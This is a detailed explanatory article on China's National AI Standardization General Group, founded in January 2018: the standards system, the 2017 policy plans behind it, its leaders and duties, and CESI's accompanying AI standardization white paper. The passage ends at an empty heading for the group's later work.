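# The founding of China's National AI Standardization General Group in January 2018

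## How China makes standards, and the 2017 plans that called for AI standards

On 18 January 2018 the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the state body that plans and issues the country's national standards, founded the National AI Standardization General Group (国家人工智能标准化总体组) to plan and coordinate Chinese AI standards. On the same day it set up an Expert Advisory Group of senior scientists for the General Group. The General Group's secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

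### What a Chinese standard is

A technical standard is a published document that sets out terms, data formats, requirements or test methods, so that products from different makers work together and buyers can compare them. The Chinese standard GB/T 26237.2-2011, for example, sets the format in which a fingerprint reader records the ridge endings and forks that software uses to match prints. With a common format, a bank can buy readers from one company and matching software from another.

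The Standardization Law governs who may issue standards. China's legislature revised it in November 2017, and the revised law took effect on 1 January 2018, seventeen days before SAC founded the General Group. National standards apply across the country. Where no national standard exists, the ministry in charge of a sector can issue an industry standard for that sector. Association standards, which had no clear legal status before the revision, come from trade associations, learned societies and company alliances. Local governments and companies can also write standards.

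The law also separates mandatory standards from recommended ones. With narrow exceptions, only national standards can now be mandatory, and the law limits mandatory standards to matters such as health, safety, national security and the environment. Nobody may make or sell a product that fails a mandatory standard. Mandatory national standards carry the prefix GB, recommended national standards GB/T, and recommended standards for the electronics industry SJ/T.

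Standards labeled "recommended" carry more weight in practice than the word suggests. DigiChina, a project that translates and studies Chinese technology policy, compares many domestic standards to regulation in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018), because auditors can check companies against them even when they are not formally binding. Officials often use these standards to fill in the details of a broader law.

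A recommended national standard starts as a proposal, which may come from a company, an institute or a ministry. If SAC accepts the proposal, it assigns a project number and a technical committee (TC), a standing body of specialists from companies, universities, research institutes and government. A drafting group under the committee writes a text, circulates it for comment and revises it. The committee then reviews the draft and sends it to SAC, which approves, numbers and publishes the standard. Companies do much of the drafting. In *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (2024), Zhu, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes the system for AI as "state-guided but enterprise-led".

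The process can be slow. CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）*, the white paper that accompanied the launch in January 2018, lists AI-related standards. One of them, a format for exchanging DNA data, had a project number from 2008 and was still in development almost ten years later.

### SAC, MIIT and CESI

SAC decides which committees exist and which subjects each one covers. When it founded the General Group in January 2018, it was part of the General Administration of Quality Supervision, Inspection and Quarantine. In March 2018, a reorganisation of the central government merged that agency into the new State Administration for Market Regulation, and SAC moved with it.

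MIIT oversees the electronics, software and telecommunications industries and issues industry standards for them. It issued AI standards without a technical committee of its own until December 2024, when it created an AI committee, its first in any field, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024).

CESI, also known as the Fourth Electronics Research Institute, belongs to MIIT but also runs the secretariats of SAC committees, including those for information technology and information security. Its staff therefore organise much of the work of turning drafts into national standards, but it has no power to regulate. SESEC, a project that posts a European standardization expert to China, notes that readers took the 2018 white paper as the work of a professional institute and not of a state agency, although SAC had guided it. Readers could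 use it only as a general reference. The General Group gave CESI a role in a body backed by SAC's authority.

### Five committees for one technology

China had AI standards well before 2018. The oldest on CESI's list is a 2001 vocabulary of basic AI concepts and expert systems. Three more vocabularies, on speech, machine learning and neural networks, followed in 2006. All four came from TC 28, the committee for information technology. By 2018 TC 28 had subcommittees on biometrics, computer graphics and user interfaces, and the user interface subcommittee had groups for voice, motion and brain–computer interaction. TC 28's working groups on big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things dealt with the systems AI runs on.

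Four other committees were each responsible for part of the same technology. TC 159, for automation, had written standards on the vocabulary, grippers and coordinate systems of industrial robots. TC 242, for audio and video, was working on virtual-reality sound and on health wristbands for old people. TC 260 handled information security, including the security of biometric systems, car electronics and industrial controls. TC 268 covered intelligent transport, mainly the short-range radio links between vehicles and roads.

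The committees' work overlapped. TC 28's biometrics subcommittee was drafting general requirements for fingerprint recognition devices while TC 260 was drafting technical requirements for fingerprint recognition systems, and both committees had projects on face recognition. The work was split because TC 28 dealt with how a device performs and TC 260 with how it resists attack, but a manufacturer would have to satisfy both. Work on connected cars overlapped in a similar way. TC 260 was writing a guide to the cybersecurity of car electronics, and TC 268 had standards for data security and digital certificates in traffic systems.

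The standards also had a gap in machine learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. CESI listed only two, one on representing and compressing neural networks and one on measuring the performance of trained models, and both were still only planned. No committee worked mainly on machine learning.

CESI concluded that each committee worked only within its own field and that China lacked a mechanism to coordinate them. It called for clearer boundaries to prevent overlapping and duplicate work. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018) states in its preface, in English translation, that the existing "scattered standardization efforts are insufficient to fully support the entire AI field". CESI was not neutral, because it was about to host the secretariat of the new coordinating body, but its own list of projects supports the complaint.

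### The State Council's Development Plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan is best known for its goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also mentions standards often. DigiChina counted 24 uses of the Chinese word for "standards", compared with 26 of the word for "policy".

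The main passage is in the chapter on supporting measures, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council calls for research on a framework of AI standards and names four principles for it: security, availability, interoperability and traceability. It wants officials to gradually establish standards for the foundations of AI, interoperability, applications in particular industries, network security and privacy. Industry associations for driverless cars and service robots are to speed up their own standards. The State Council also encourages Chinese companies to join or lead the writing of international standards, as a way to get their products into foreign markets.

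The State Council's 2017 plan set a loose goal of having "initial AI technology standards" by 2020, listed in the same sentence as service systems and industrial supply chains. It set a target of more than 150 billion yuan for the size of the core AI industry by the same year, but it did not specify a number of standards or assign the work to a committee. Other chapters made narrower requests, including interface and safety standards for robots, virtual reality standards, and AI standards that serve both military and civilian users. The plan also gave companies the primary role in developing standards for commercial products.

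The State Council also asks for an ethical framework for cooperation between people and machines, a code of conduct for designers of AI products, and rules for tracing who is responsible when something goes wrong. Under security supervision, it calls for test methods, a cross-field test platform, and security certification of AI products. China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, and the ability to assess and control AI security risks by 2025.

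Neither of these passages contains the word "standard" in the English text, but the test methods and certification schemes that the State Council wanted would still need standards, because a laboratory cannot certify a product without an agreed description of what counts as a pass. Security and privacy appear in the passage on standards, while ethics appears under laws, regulations and codes of conduct. Six months later, however, CESI made safety and ethics a branch of its proposed standards system.

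### MIIT's Three-Year Action Plan

MIIT turned the industrial part of this programme into targets for 2018–2020 in its Three-Year Action Plan. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) dates the plan to 12 December 2017, while SESEC's *Analysis on Policies and Standards on the Development of AI in China* (2021) gives 14 December. The ministry wrote that it had drafted the plan to implement the State Council's Development Plan and "Made in China 2025", the country's policy for advanced manufacturing.

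This document is much more concrete. It covers eight groups of products, from connected vehicles and drones to translation systems, and MIIT set numerical goals for several of them. By 2020, Chinese speech recognition was to reach an average accuracy of 96 percent across different settings, and more than 92 percent at a distance of five metres. Face recognition in busy, changing scenes was to detect more than 97 percent of faces and identify more than 90 percent correctly. Such figures mean little unless everyone measures in the same way, because a company that tests its microphone in a quiet room will report a better score than one that tests in a car.

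The plan covers standards under the last of its four tasks, building support systems for the industry. MIIT wanted an AI industry standards system by 2020, with standards for common foundations, connectivity, security and privacy, and applications in particular industries. It asked for a pilot testing platform run by third parties, standard test data sets, and a system to evaluate how intelligent, reliable and safe key products are. Like the State Council, it encouraged companies to take part in international standards work. It also made a few requests about single products, such as standards for the computing platforms of connected vehicles and a common way of collecting medical images.

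In the chapter on implementation, MIIT also asked government, companies, industry alliances and think tanks to build "mechanisms to strengthen technical research, standards, and other aspects of coordination".

### Which plan was the mandate?

Accounts disagree on which of the two documents led to the General Group. SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025*, a report on a standards conference in Beijing, traces the founding to the State Council's Development Plan. At the time, the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese newspaper, treated it as a response to the Action Plan MIIT had issued the month before. The newspaper's report survives in a rough English version, workwearchina's *National Artificial Intelligence Standardization Overall Group established to promote AI standardization process* (2019).

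Neither plan requires a coordinating group for AI standards. The Development Plan describes the standards work but does not specify who would organise it. The omission is more telling there because the State Council used that plan to order the creation of other bodies. These were an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to implement the plan, and an AI Strategy Advisory Committee to study long-term questions and advise on major policy. The committee is separate from SAC's Expert Advisory Group and has a much wider brief. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the committee's 27 members.

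The Action Plan comes closer, since it calls for better coordination on standards. But that call also covers research and many other things, and it names no new body and no role for SAC. An MIIT industrial plan would be an odd place to give SAC instructions, since SAC did not report to the ministry.

The newspaper still had grounds for its reading. The Action Plan had come out only five weeks before the launch and set a 2020 deadline for a standards system. MIIT's Science and Technology Department, which issued the plan, had also joined SAC in guiding CESI's early work on the white paper. But Zhao Bo, the head of CESI and of the new General Group, seems to have had the State Council's Development Plan in mind when he spoke to the same newspaper. He said that the infrastructure, policies, regulations and standards suited to AI urgently needed improvement, which nearly repeats a sentence in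 that plan's opening chapter.

CESI gave a third explanation, the lack of coordination among the committees. In the white paper's section on organisation, it described this problem and then reported that SAC had approved the two groups, but it cited neither plan. Elsewhere in the white paper, CESI mentioned both plans and recommended carrying out their requirements on standards.

Most likely, the Development Plan supplied the political authority, the Action Plan added a deadline, and SAC chose the form of the new body itself. SAC already managed the committees, so it needed no special order to put a coordinating group over them. It is therefore too strong to call either document a "mandate" if that means an instruction to found the General Group.

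### Pressure from abroad: ISO/IEC SC 42

The committees that write international standards had run into the same difficulty a few months earlier. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share an information technology committee, JTC 1. According to CESI, JTC 1 surveyed twelve of its subcommittees and working groups between 29 July and 31 August 2017 about how far their work involved AI. The questions ranged from interoperability and software engineering to privacy, risk and ethics. JTC 1 concluded that AI needed its own body, and created Subcommittee 42 (ISO/IEC SC 42) at its plenary meeting in October 2017.

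The new subcommittee was to work on foundational standards, computational methods, trustworthiness and societal concerns. Two projects were ready for it, one on AI concepts and terminology and the other on a framework for systems that use machine learning. The subjects mattered to China because many Chinese standards begin as international ones. For example, the fingerprint format standard GB/T 26237.2 is a modified version of a 2005 ISO/IEC standard, and several others in the same series have a similar origin. Chinese standards could adopt SC 42's definitions in the same way.

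Chinese officials had wider reasons to want a part in drafting standards. DigiChina describes a long-standing concern that China had no say when others set the rules of the global internet, and a wish to avoid a repeat with AI. There was also a financial motive, because a standard often incorporates patented technology, and the patent owner then collects royalties from other companies that build to the standard.

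JTC 1 had created a new subcommittee, SC 42, to write AI standards itself. SAC instead put a coordinating group above its existing committees, and China did not have a matching subcommittee until 2020. In the meantime, Chinese delegates needed positions on subjects that were spread across several committees at home, such as trustworthiness. They had little time to prepare, because SC 42 was due to hold its first plenary meeting in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, exactly three months after SAC founded the General Group.

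## The launch on 18 January 2018: leaders, members and duties

The fullest account of the launch is the 21st Century Business Herald's report, which the blog workwearchina reposted in machine translation. The reporter named the heads of both groups, described their duties, and quoted Zhao Bo and one of his deputies, along with one executive from each of two companies. The reporter didn't mention a venue, host or programme, so these four people may have spoken at a ceremony or only in interviews.

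CESI released its white paper alongside the announcement. Synced's *China Aims to Get the Jump on AI Standardization*, published the following week, links to a copy on CESI's website with a file name that begins 20180118090346. If that is a time stamp, CESI uploaded the file a few minutes after nine on the morning of the launch.

The two groups' remit covers only standards, so Synced's reporter was too broad in writing that they would oversee the planning and deployment of China's AI development. On the white paper's title page, CESI credits the Second Industry Department (工业二部) of SAC with guiding the paper. Synced instead credited a "Second Ministry of Industry", which does not exist. Dai Hong headed the SAC department in March 2018, when Dai and Zhao, the head of CESI, both attended a conference on big data standards. The same department probably also handled the founding of the two groups.

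The government had used a similar arrangement in 2016, when it set up three groups for standards in intelligent manufacturing: a Coordination Group, a General Working Group and an Advisory Group. According to SESEC, the Coordination Group was to guide standards work at home and abroad and develop plans for it. SAC set up only two groups for AI, and gave the General Group the duties that the Coordination Group had in manufacturing.

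### Zhao Bo and his deputies

Zhao Bo led the General Group while head of CESI. In workwearchina's version of the report, his deputies came from Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Beihang University, an institute for instrumentation and "HKUST". The reporter named only one deputy, Wu Wenjun, a professor at Beihang. The instrumentation body is probably the Instrumentation Technology and Economy Institute, which CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) lists as a contributor.

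"HKUST" here is almost certainly a mistranslation of iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company, not a reference to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. iFlytek's Chinese name, 科大讯飞, begins with 科大, a common abbreviation of "university of science and technology" that people in Hong Kong also use for HKUST. The reporter quoted a vice president of this "HKUST" who spoke "as an enterprise in the artificial intelligence industry", which a university administrator would be unlikely to do. The 2018 white paper also lists iFlytek, but not the Hong Kong university, as a contributor.

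With that correction, the deputies came from two companies, three academic institutions and one industrial research institute, and none came from a ministry. Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu all contributed to the white paper, but only Alibaba Cloud and iFlytek had a place in the leadership.

Neither SAC nor CESI appears to have published a full list of members for either group. For intelligent manufacturing, by contrast, the market regulator and MIIT published the names of new members when they reconstituted the three groups in May 2020. Without such a list for AI, it is impossible to check whether the committees for robots, audio and video, security and transport had seats on the body that was to coordinate them.

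### Pan Yunhe and the Expert Advisory Group

Pan Yunhe, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, headed the Expert Advisory Group. The 21st Century Business Herald described its members as well-known AI experts and scholars from across the country. They were to advise the General Group on its plans, the standards system and policy measures. In 2025 SESEC called the advisory group a "think tank" for the General Group and credited it with a pivotal role in shaping China's AI standards, but gave no example of advice that changed a plan or a standard.

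Pan already led a more prominent panel, the AI Strategy Advisory Committee, which the State Council had ordered in its 2017 Development Plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology launched it in November 2017, two months before SAC set up the Expert Advisory Group. The two panels are easy to confuse because both are made up of senior scientists and have the same chairman.

The Strategy Advisory Committee advised the government on AI policy as a whole, while the Expert Advisory Group advised a coordinating body under SAC, and only on standards. The committee's membership is public, and CSET drew its biographies of the members mainly from the websites of universities and the two national academies.

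Pan's double role linked the standards work directly to the people advising on national AI strategy. For example, he could tell the General Group early about a technology that the science ministry was about to fund. The number of other scientists who sat on both panels is unknown.

### The General Group's duties

The newspaper's list of the General Group's duties is garbled in translation, but it shares three duties with the shorter list that SESEC published in 2025: planning the standards, dividing the work among committees, and connecting basic standards with those for particular industries. The newspaper also says the General Group was responsible for both domestic and international work.

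The General Group drafts plans and policies for AI standards and designs the "standards system". This system divides AI into branches, such as terminology, machine learning or medical uses, and lists existing and planned standards under each to reveal gaps and duplicates. In the 2021 white paper, CESI wrote that the system should be a basis for setting up national standards projects over the following two years. A company that wants a new standard therefore has good reason to care whether the system includes its subject.

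One of the group's duties was to divide the work among committees. SESEC describes this as coordinating the "attribution of technical content in standards to the relevant committees". The machine translation has only "technical responsibility", probably from 归口, the usual Chinese term for assigning a subject to the body in charge of it. The duty addresses CESI's complaint that committees worked only within their own fields.

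Smart manufacturing, robots and connected vehicles each already had official guidelines for their standards, so in the 2021 white paper CESI included only the parts closely tied to AI and referred to the existing guidelines for the rest. This keeps the documents from contradicting each other, but two committees can still disagree about what counts as closely tied to AI.

**Connecting basic and industry standards.** The newspaper's translated text calls the link between the two kinds of standard a "transmission mechanism", and SESEC calls it a "conversion mechanism". A basic standard might define how to measure the error rate of an image recognition system. A hospital standard could then use that definition and set the maximum error rate for a scanner. Without such a link, hospitals, factories and car makers might each invent a different measure. Neither source explains how the mechanism works,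 for instance whether a sector's drafters must consult the General Group before departing from a basic standard.

**Domestic and international work.** China needed a common position on each draft from ISO/IEC SC 42, and the General Group brought together people from several of the fields involved. The formal channel was still TC 28, the Chinese counterpart of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. SESEC's 2025 list leaves out this duty, perhaps because China's SC 42 had existed for five years by then.

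The verbs in both lists are "draw up", "coordinate" and "establish". Neither list gives the General Group the power to approve a standard or overrule a committee. Its influence came from its position under SAC, which had both powers.

### The secretariat and the difference from a technical committee

CESI did more for the General Group than a secretariat's usual work of preparing meetings and papers and keeping work going between meetings. According to the 2021 white paper, CESI leads the work on the AI standards system and relies on the General Group to bring together companies, universities, research institutes and users. In other words, CESI's staff organised the drafting, while the members supplied expertise and agreement. CESI's president still presented the General Group's work report in 2025.

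Because CESI also ran the secretariats of TC 28 and TC 260, its staff could compare the two committees' drafts at an early stage. This position also gave CESI an interest in which committee got each subject. By 2020 Zhao was a deputy chairman of TC 28, so giving a subject to TC 28 rather than, for example, the automation committee would have favoured a committee he helped to lead.

The General Group is not a technical committee, unlike the Chinese AI subcommittee set up under TC 28 in 2020 to develop standards texts within one field. According to Huanqiu's account of the subcommittee's first meeting, *全国信标委人工智能分委会成立大会暨第一次全体会议在京召开* (2020), an official read out the document approving it, and the members discussed its charter. The subcommittee had 48 expert members and 173 institutional members. A working group dealt with foundations, and four study groups covered models and algorithms, chips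 and systems, products and services, and trustworthiness.

The General Group works across fields, before drafting begins. It proposes which standards China needs and which committee should write each one. That committee then organises the drafting and reviews the text. Huanqiu reported that at the same meeting in 2020, Guo Huanxin, a standards official at the State Administration for Market Regulation, said the approval of the General Group and the Expert Advisory Group had created a mechanism to plan and coordinate AI standards. Guo attributed the approval to the agency, although SAC had joined it only in March 2018, after the launch.

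English accounts have blurred the distinction. China Policy's briefing on the same meeting, *new AI standards committee emphasises global collaboration*, calls the General Group a "national AI standardisation committee". It also wrongly places the new subcommittee under TC 260, the information security committee, instead of TC 28.

### An illustration: a test for face recognition

This example is invented, but it uses the real committees and the ordinary procedure. Suppose two companies each advertise a face recognition system with 99 percent accuracy. One tested its system on passport photographs, and the other on pictures from a crowded station. A buyer cannot compare the two figures, so China needs a standard test.

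The General Group would first place the test in its plan. It would check the biometric recognition branch of the standards system for existing or planned standards on the same subject. It would find two interested committees, TC 28's biometrics subcommittee and TC 260.

Next, the General Group would propose a division of the work. The biometrics subcommittee could handle accuracy testing. TC 260 could cover the protection of stored face data and defenses against attacks with printed photographs or masks. Both committees would need to use the same terms, or a manufacturer might have to test one product twice under two definitions of an error. If the committees could not agree, SAC would decide.

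Once SAC had accepted a formal proposal for the test, a drafting group under the biometrics subcommittee would write the text. The group would have to specify the lighting, the camera distance, the mix of ages in the test pictures and how to count errors.

A face recognition system gives each pair of pictures a similarity score and accepts the pair as a match if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a laboratory compares 100,000 pairs of pictures of different people, and the system wrongly accepts 100 of them. Its false match rate is 100 / 100,000, or 0.1 percent. If the laboratory also compares 10,000 pairs that each show the same person twice, and the system wrongly rejects 300, its false non-match rate is 300 / 10,000, or 3 percent.

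If the maker raises the threshold, the system might wrongly accept only 10 pairs of different people (0.01 percent) but reject 800 pairs of the same person (8 percent). A company could advertise the better number from each test of the same software, so the standard might require every maker to set the false match rate at 0.1 percent and report the false non-match rate at that setting.

The draft would then go through the usual comments and review before SAC approved it. The General Group would have no vote at this stage.

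The General Group's third duty would matter once the standard was published. The body that writes standards for banks could adopt the test and require a false match rate of 0.001 percent for payments, because a wrong match could cost a customer money. A standard for office attendance machines could use the same test with a looser limit. Both industries would measure errors the same way, so a camera maker could use one laboratory report for both. The General Group could also pass the method to the Chinese delegates who work on biometric standards at ISO and IEC.

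### What the participants wanted

Zhao told the 21st Century Business Herald that standards were "the commanding height of industrial competition" and affected how well Chinese products sold abroad. He was also concerned that many AI products were already on the market, but the quality of face recognition systems, smart speakers and service robots was uneven. He wanted common standards to raise their quality and help other companies adopt technical advances quickly.

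The newspaper also raised problems that better products alone would not solve, including the privacy of iPhone users' fingerprints and the trolley problem, the question of whom a driverless car should protect when it cannot avoid hurting someone. The reporter also described how large companies tied customers to their own deep learning frameworks, the software libraries used to build and train neural networks. Users then found it hard to move their data to another supplier. Interface standards could make switching easier, but they would also weaken a hold on customers that benefited some of the companies whose help the General Group needed.

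Wu said that basic, technical and ethical standards would all be key considerations for the General Group, and that research on them would proceed together. This was a commitment not to leave ethics until the technical work was finished. This approach was also harder, because a drafting group can check an error rate in a laboratory but has no comparable test for whether a driverless car made the right choice.

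The iFlytek vice president said the overall framework should come first, and that the industry then needed to settle which capabilities a product must have before a company may call it "intelligent". The vice president also asked for standards on interfaces, data and evaluation. The definition mattered commercially because a strict one would favour companies with strong technology over those that only used the label, and iFlytek had a deputy head in the group that would plan the definition.

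Song Zhe (also given as Song Zhe-hsuan in the translated article), a Huawei vice president for cloud strategy and business development, said that open-source software, which anyone may use and change, had become a de facto standard in the industry. Song recommended taking open source into account throughout the standards process so that companies would apply the standards after publication.

The Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) is an example of what Song meant. Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and other companies released this open format in 2017 so that developers could move a trained model from one framework to another. No national standards body had to approve it. By 2021, according to CESI, chip and hardware makers including Intel, Nvidia and Huawei supported ONNX. If a Chinese committee had spent several years on an incompatible format, Chinese industry might have had no use for it.

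Song's proposal had a drawback for a government that wanted more influence over technical rules. Standards built around the most popular open-source tools would have been easier for Chinese companies to adopt, but they would have followed design choices made largely outside China. The companies named as the creators of ONNX were all American, and in 2020 China Policy still noted that all the prominent AI development platforms were foreign.

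## The white paper released with the launch

CESI's white paper gave the new General Group a first plan. The paper, which is 98 pages long by Synced's count, covers AI technology, the industry, standards in China and abroad, and a proposed structure for Chinese AI standards. CESI called it only an "initial link" between the technology, the industry and standards work, and promised to revise it as the field developed.

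### Thirty contributors and two dates

CESI led the drafting, with guidance from SAC. The white paper lists 30 contributors, including CESI. Nine are universities or research institutes, among them Tsinghua, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other 21 are companies. Most are Chinese, such as Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance and China Telecom, but IBM, Intel and Panasonic contributed through their Chinese units. An appendix describes ten uses of AI, from Alibaba's traffic management to Tencent's medical imaging. All ten came from Chinese companies, which CESI invited readers to contact for details, so the appendix also served as advertising.

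Contributing to the white paper did not make an institution a member of the General Group. According to workwearchina, one of the group's deputy heads came from an instrumentation institute that is not among the thirty contributors. No full list of members is public, and the white paper is not evidence that IBM, Intel or Panasonic were members. CESI named the General Group as a guiding body for the 2021 edition, but the group did not guide the 2018 edition.

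The white paper's cover is dated only "January 2018". The file address that Synced published points to 18 January, the day of the launch, but CSET (2018) dates the source of its English translation to 24 January. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, also gives 24 January as the release date. CESI probably posted the paper on the day of the launch and again six days later, since CSET worked from a copy at a different address. That address contains the digits 20180124135528, or 13:55 on 24 January if they are a time stamp. Whether CESI changed the text in between is unknown.

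### Scattered standards and an early start

CESI wanted to bring China's scattered standards together in a system that would show which ones depended on which others. It also described obstacles that better coordination could not remove. The industry did not agree on what AI was or how to measure a product's intelligence. Standards for machine learning and language processing needed strong support from Chinese laboratories and companies, whose capacity for innovation still had to improve. CESI also expected disputes over safety and ethics, because standards in those areas tend to lag behind the technology.

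CESI still argued that China should move early. It said that no country had a complete set of AI standards, so China was "basically on the same starting line" as the rest of the world and could take the lead, but might lose the chance if it waited.

This was a fair description of general AI standards. ISO/IEC SC 42 had only two projects, and CESI reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had neither published nor begun an AI standard. The description was less accurate for particular technologies such as biometrics, where the international subcommittee had already published 121 standards by CESI's count. The IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, had approved seven projects on the ethics of AI and data, including one on transparency and one on algorithmic bias. CESI also conceded that China was well behind developed countries in core algorithms,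 high-end chips and key equipment.

Twenty of the Chinese standards in the white paper's appendix adopt ISO or ISO/IEC texts, nineteen on biometrics and one on industrial robots. For each, the appendix gives the number of the international standard and whether the Chinese text is identical to it or modified. DigiChina reversed the relationship when it reported that ISO/IEC was adopting twenty Chinese standards.

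### The six parts of the standards system

CESI drew its proposed system as five layers, with safety and ethics as a sixth part alongside them. The bottom layer, basic standards, covers terminology, reference architecture, data and testing. For example, CESI planned a guide to grading how intelligent an AI system is, although it admitted that any such scale would be difficult and contentious.

The platform and support layer covers what AI runs on, including cloud computing, sensors, chips and large data systems. One planned standard, a guide to evaluating the performance of AI chips, would give buyers a common basis for comparing chips.

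Key technologies come next: machine learning, language processing, computer vision, human–computer interaction, biometrics, and virtual and augmented reality. In this category, CESI planned a standard for representing and compressing neural networks. Like ONNX, the standard would make moving between software frameworks easier, so users' data would not be tied to one platform.

The products and services layer covers robots, vehicles, devices such as smartphones, and AI services. The only standard planned for it was a general specification for customer service robots. The top layer, applications, adapts the others to fields such as manufacturing, transport, finance and medicine. CESI planned technical requirements for systems that help doctors read medical images.

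The only standard planned for safety and ethics covered "security situational awareness", which generally means collecting signs of attack from across a system and warning its operators.

The appendix lists 200 standards in all. CESI had no total for each stage, but a count of the entries gives these figures:

| Part | Published | In development | Planned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
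| Platform and support | 8 | 19 | 6 | 33 |
| Key technologies | 23 | 27 | 17 | 67 |
| Products and services | 18 | 4 | 1 | 23 |
| Applications | 24 | 28 | 3 | 55 |
| Safety and ethics | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| All | 81 | 88 | 31 | 200 |

The total makes China's AI standards look more developed than they were. The list includes ten parts of a home network standard, a table of data names for thermometers, and a 1996 radio specification for reconnaissance drones. Only twelve titles contain the term "artificial intelligence". Four of those are the vocabularies from 2001 and 2006, and the other eight were only planned.

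CESI considered all 31 planned standards urgent. DigiChina reports 23 urgent standards, but CESI's table lists 31. Eight of the standards concern voice interaction, including a guide to evaluating smart speakers, and none concern language processing outside speech.

### Safety, ethics and privacy

CESI treated safety, ethics and privacy as conditions for public trust. DigiChina translated the whole discussion, which covers much more than the list of standards.

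On safety, CESI worried first that an AI system makes decisions without further instructions, so its designers may not foresee the results. It also worried that AI is hard to control with the methods used for older dangerous technologies. Nuclear technology needs expensive facilities, but anyone with the right skills can build an AI product anywhere, and regulators cannot easily trace how it spreads. CESI concluded that designers must give AI systems goals that match the interests and ethics of most people, so that the systems make relatively safe decisions even in new situations. It also wanted clear duties for developers, manufacturers, service providers and users, and common international rules.

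The ethics discussion starts from the principle that AI should serve human interests. As an example of a failure, CESI describes a university that trains software on past admissions decisions. If the university used to discriminate against women, the software may learn to do the same and make the bias worse.

The second principle is liability. People need to know why a system made a decision before they can decide who is responsible for it, so CESI asked for transparency about the algorithm and its data. It also wanted supervision of algorithms and reasonable reviews of commercial uses, but would let companies keep their core parameters secret. CESI did not explain how a reviewer would check a system whose parameters stayed secret. It admitted that engineers often ignored ethics and that the industry had not balanced trade secrets against transparency.

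CESI's main privacy concern was that software can infer private facts from public data, or learn about a person's friends and relatives from that person's online behaviour. Consent offers little protection against this, because users cannot know in advance what they are agreeing to reveal, and their friends and relatives have not consented. CESI wanted direct rules on collecting and using data, limits on such inferences, and standard procedures for developers. It also suggested software agents that would manage each person's permissions. Although the paper was written under the guidance of a state agency, it warned that government departments and individual officials might misuse personal data.

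CESI proposed that the standards system cover a reference architecture for AI security, security risks, ethical design and safety assessment. It also wanted security requirements and test methods for algorithms, products and whole systems. Further standards would deal with particular uses, such as robots, self-driving cars, surveillance and finance. For finance, CESI mentioned the misuse of customer data held in back-end systems.

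Very little of this appears in the appendix, which lists 200 standards. Of the ten under safety and ethics, six concern the Internet of Things, two cloud computing and one biometric identity checks. The tenth, on security situational awareness, is the only one about AI in general. Seven standards elsewhere in the list, including requirements for industrial and educational robots, also have safety or security in their titles. That brings the total to 17, but no title in the list mentions ethics or privacy.

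These figures somewhat understate the work under way. Elsewhere in the white paper, CESI names eight projects of TC 260, the information security committee, but the appendix lists only one of them. The missing projects include security requirements for online face recognition and a cybersecurity guide for car electronics. The appendix also omits China's standard on personal information security, which DigiChina cites as a response to public concern about how companies use data.

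CESI acknowledged that few standards dealt with the safety of AI itself. This may be partly because its rule for choosing projects put urgent needs and mature subjects first. A committee could define a test for a smart speaker much sooner than a test for ethical design. CESI later set up a working group on AI and social ethics, according to Inside Privacy. A working group under TC 260 covered security in a separate paper, available in English as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019).

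### Ding, Triolo and Sacks on the white paper

In their June 2018 analysis of the white paper for DigiChina, Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks saw several economic motives besides patent royalties. Common standards would let organisations pool data and connect their systems, which would make AI more valuable. Tests for products such as service robots could also prevent accidents that might turn the public against the technology. Abroad, China wanted a "right to speak" on AI, both for national prestige and to help lead governance of safety and ethics. The analysts also saw a risk that China's assertive approach would lock industry into particular technologies and stifle competition.

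Ding, Triolo and Sacks expected substantial Chinese contributions mainly in products and applications, where companies such as Alibaba and iFlytek had the most experience. But only four of CESI's 31 planned standards were in those two layers, and 17 were in key technologies. The three also report that Chinese proposals at SC 42's first meeting, in April 2018, included neural network representation and model compression.

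Their main concern was that if China succeeded in shaping international AI standards, policy might tilt towards government-driven technical organisations, "attenuating the voices of independent civil society actors" who inform the debate in North America and Europe. They noted that no major civil society group had helped to write the white paper. Their examples of such groups were the Partnership on AI, the AI Now Institute and a community of researchers working on fairness in machine learning.

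The list of contributors supports this concern only in part. Twenty-one of the thirty contributors were companies, three of them foreign, so the white paper was far from purely a government product. The contrast with the United States is also less sharp than it looks, because large technology companies, including IBM, founded the Partnership on AI. But all thirty contributors came from industry or research, and none was a consumer association or privacy organisation.

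The standards' legal status also limits the danger. Of the 169 published or developing standards in the appendix, 166 have a "T" in their numbers, which marks them as recommended. Two of the three exceptions are safety standards, for industrial robots and industrial vehicles, and the third is the drone radio specification. Companies could legally ignore most of the list unless a regulator or a customer required a particular standard. But recommended standards are influential in practice, so they can still affect people who had no part in drafting them.

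China also could not write international rules alone. Nineteen countries had full membership rights in SC 42. The American National Standards Institute won a contested election to run its secretariat, although a Huawei director, Wael Diab, became chairman.

The missing groups might have made the most difference on privacy. CESI described the problem candidly without them, but none of the 31 standards it called urgent was about privacy. Many of the companies that helped write the paper depended on personal data and had little commercial reason to ask for a privacy standard.

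## What the General Group did from 2018 to 2026

### The Beijing meeting of April 2018

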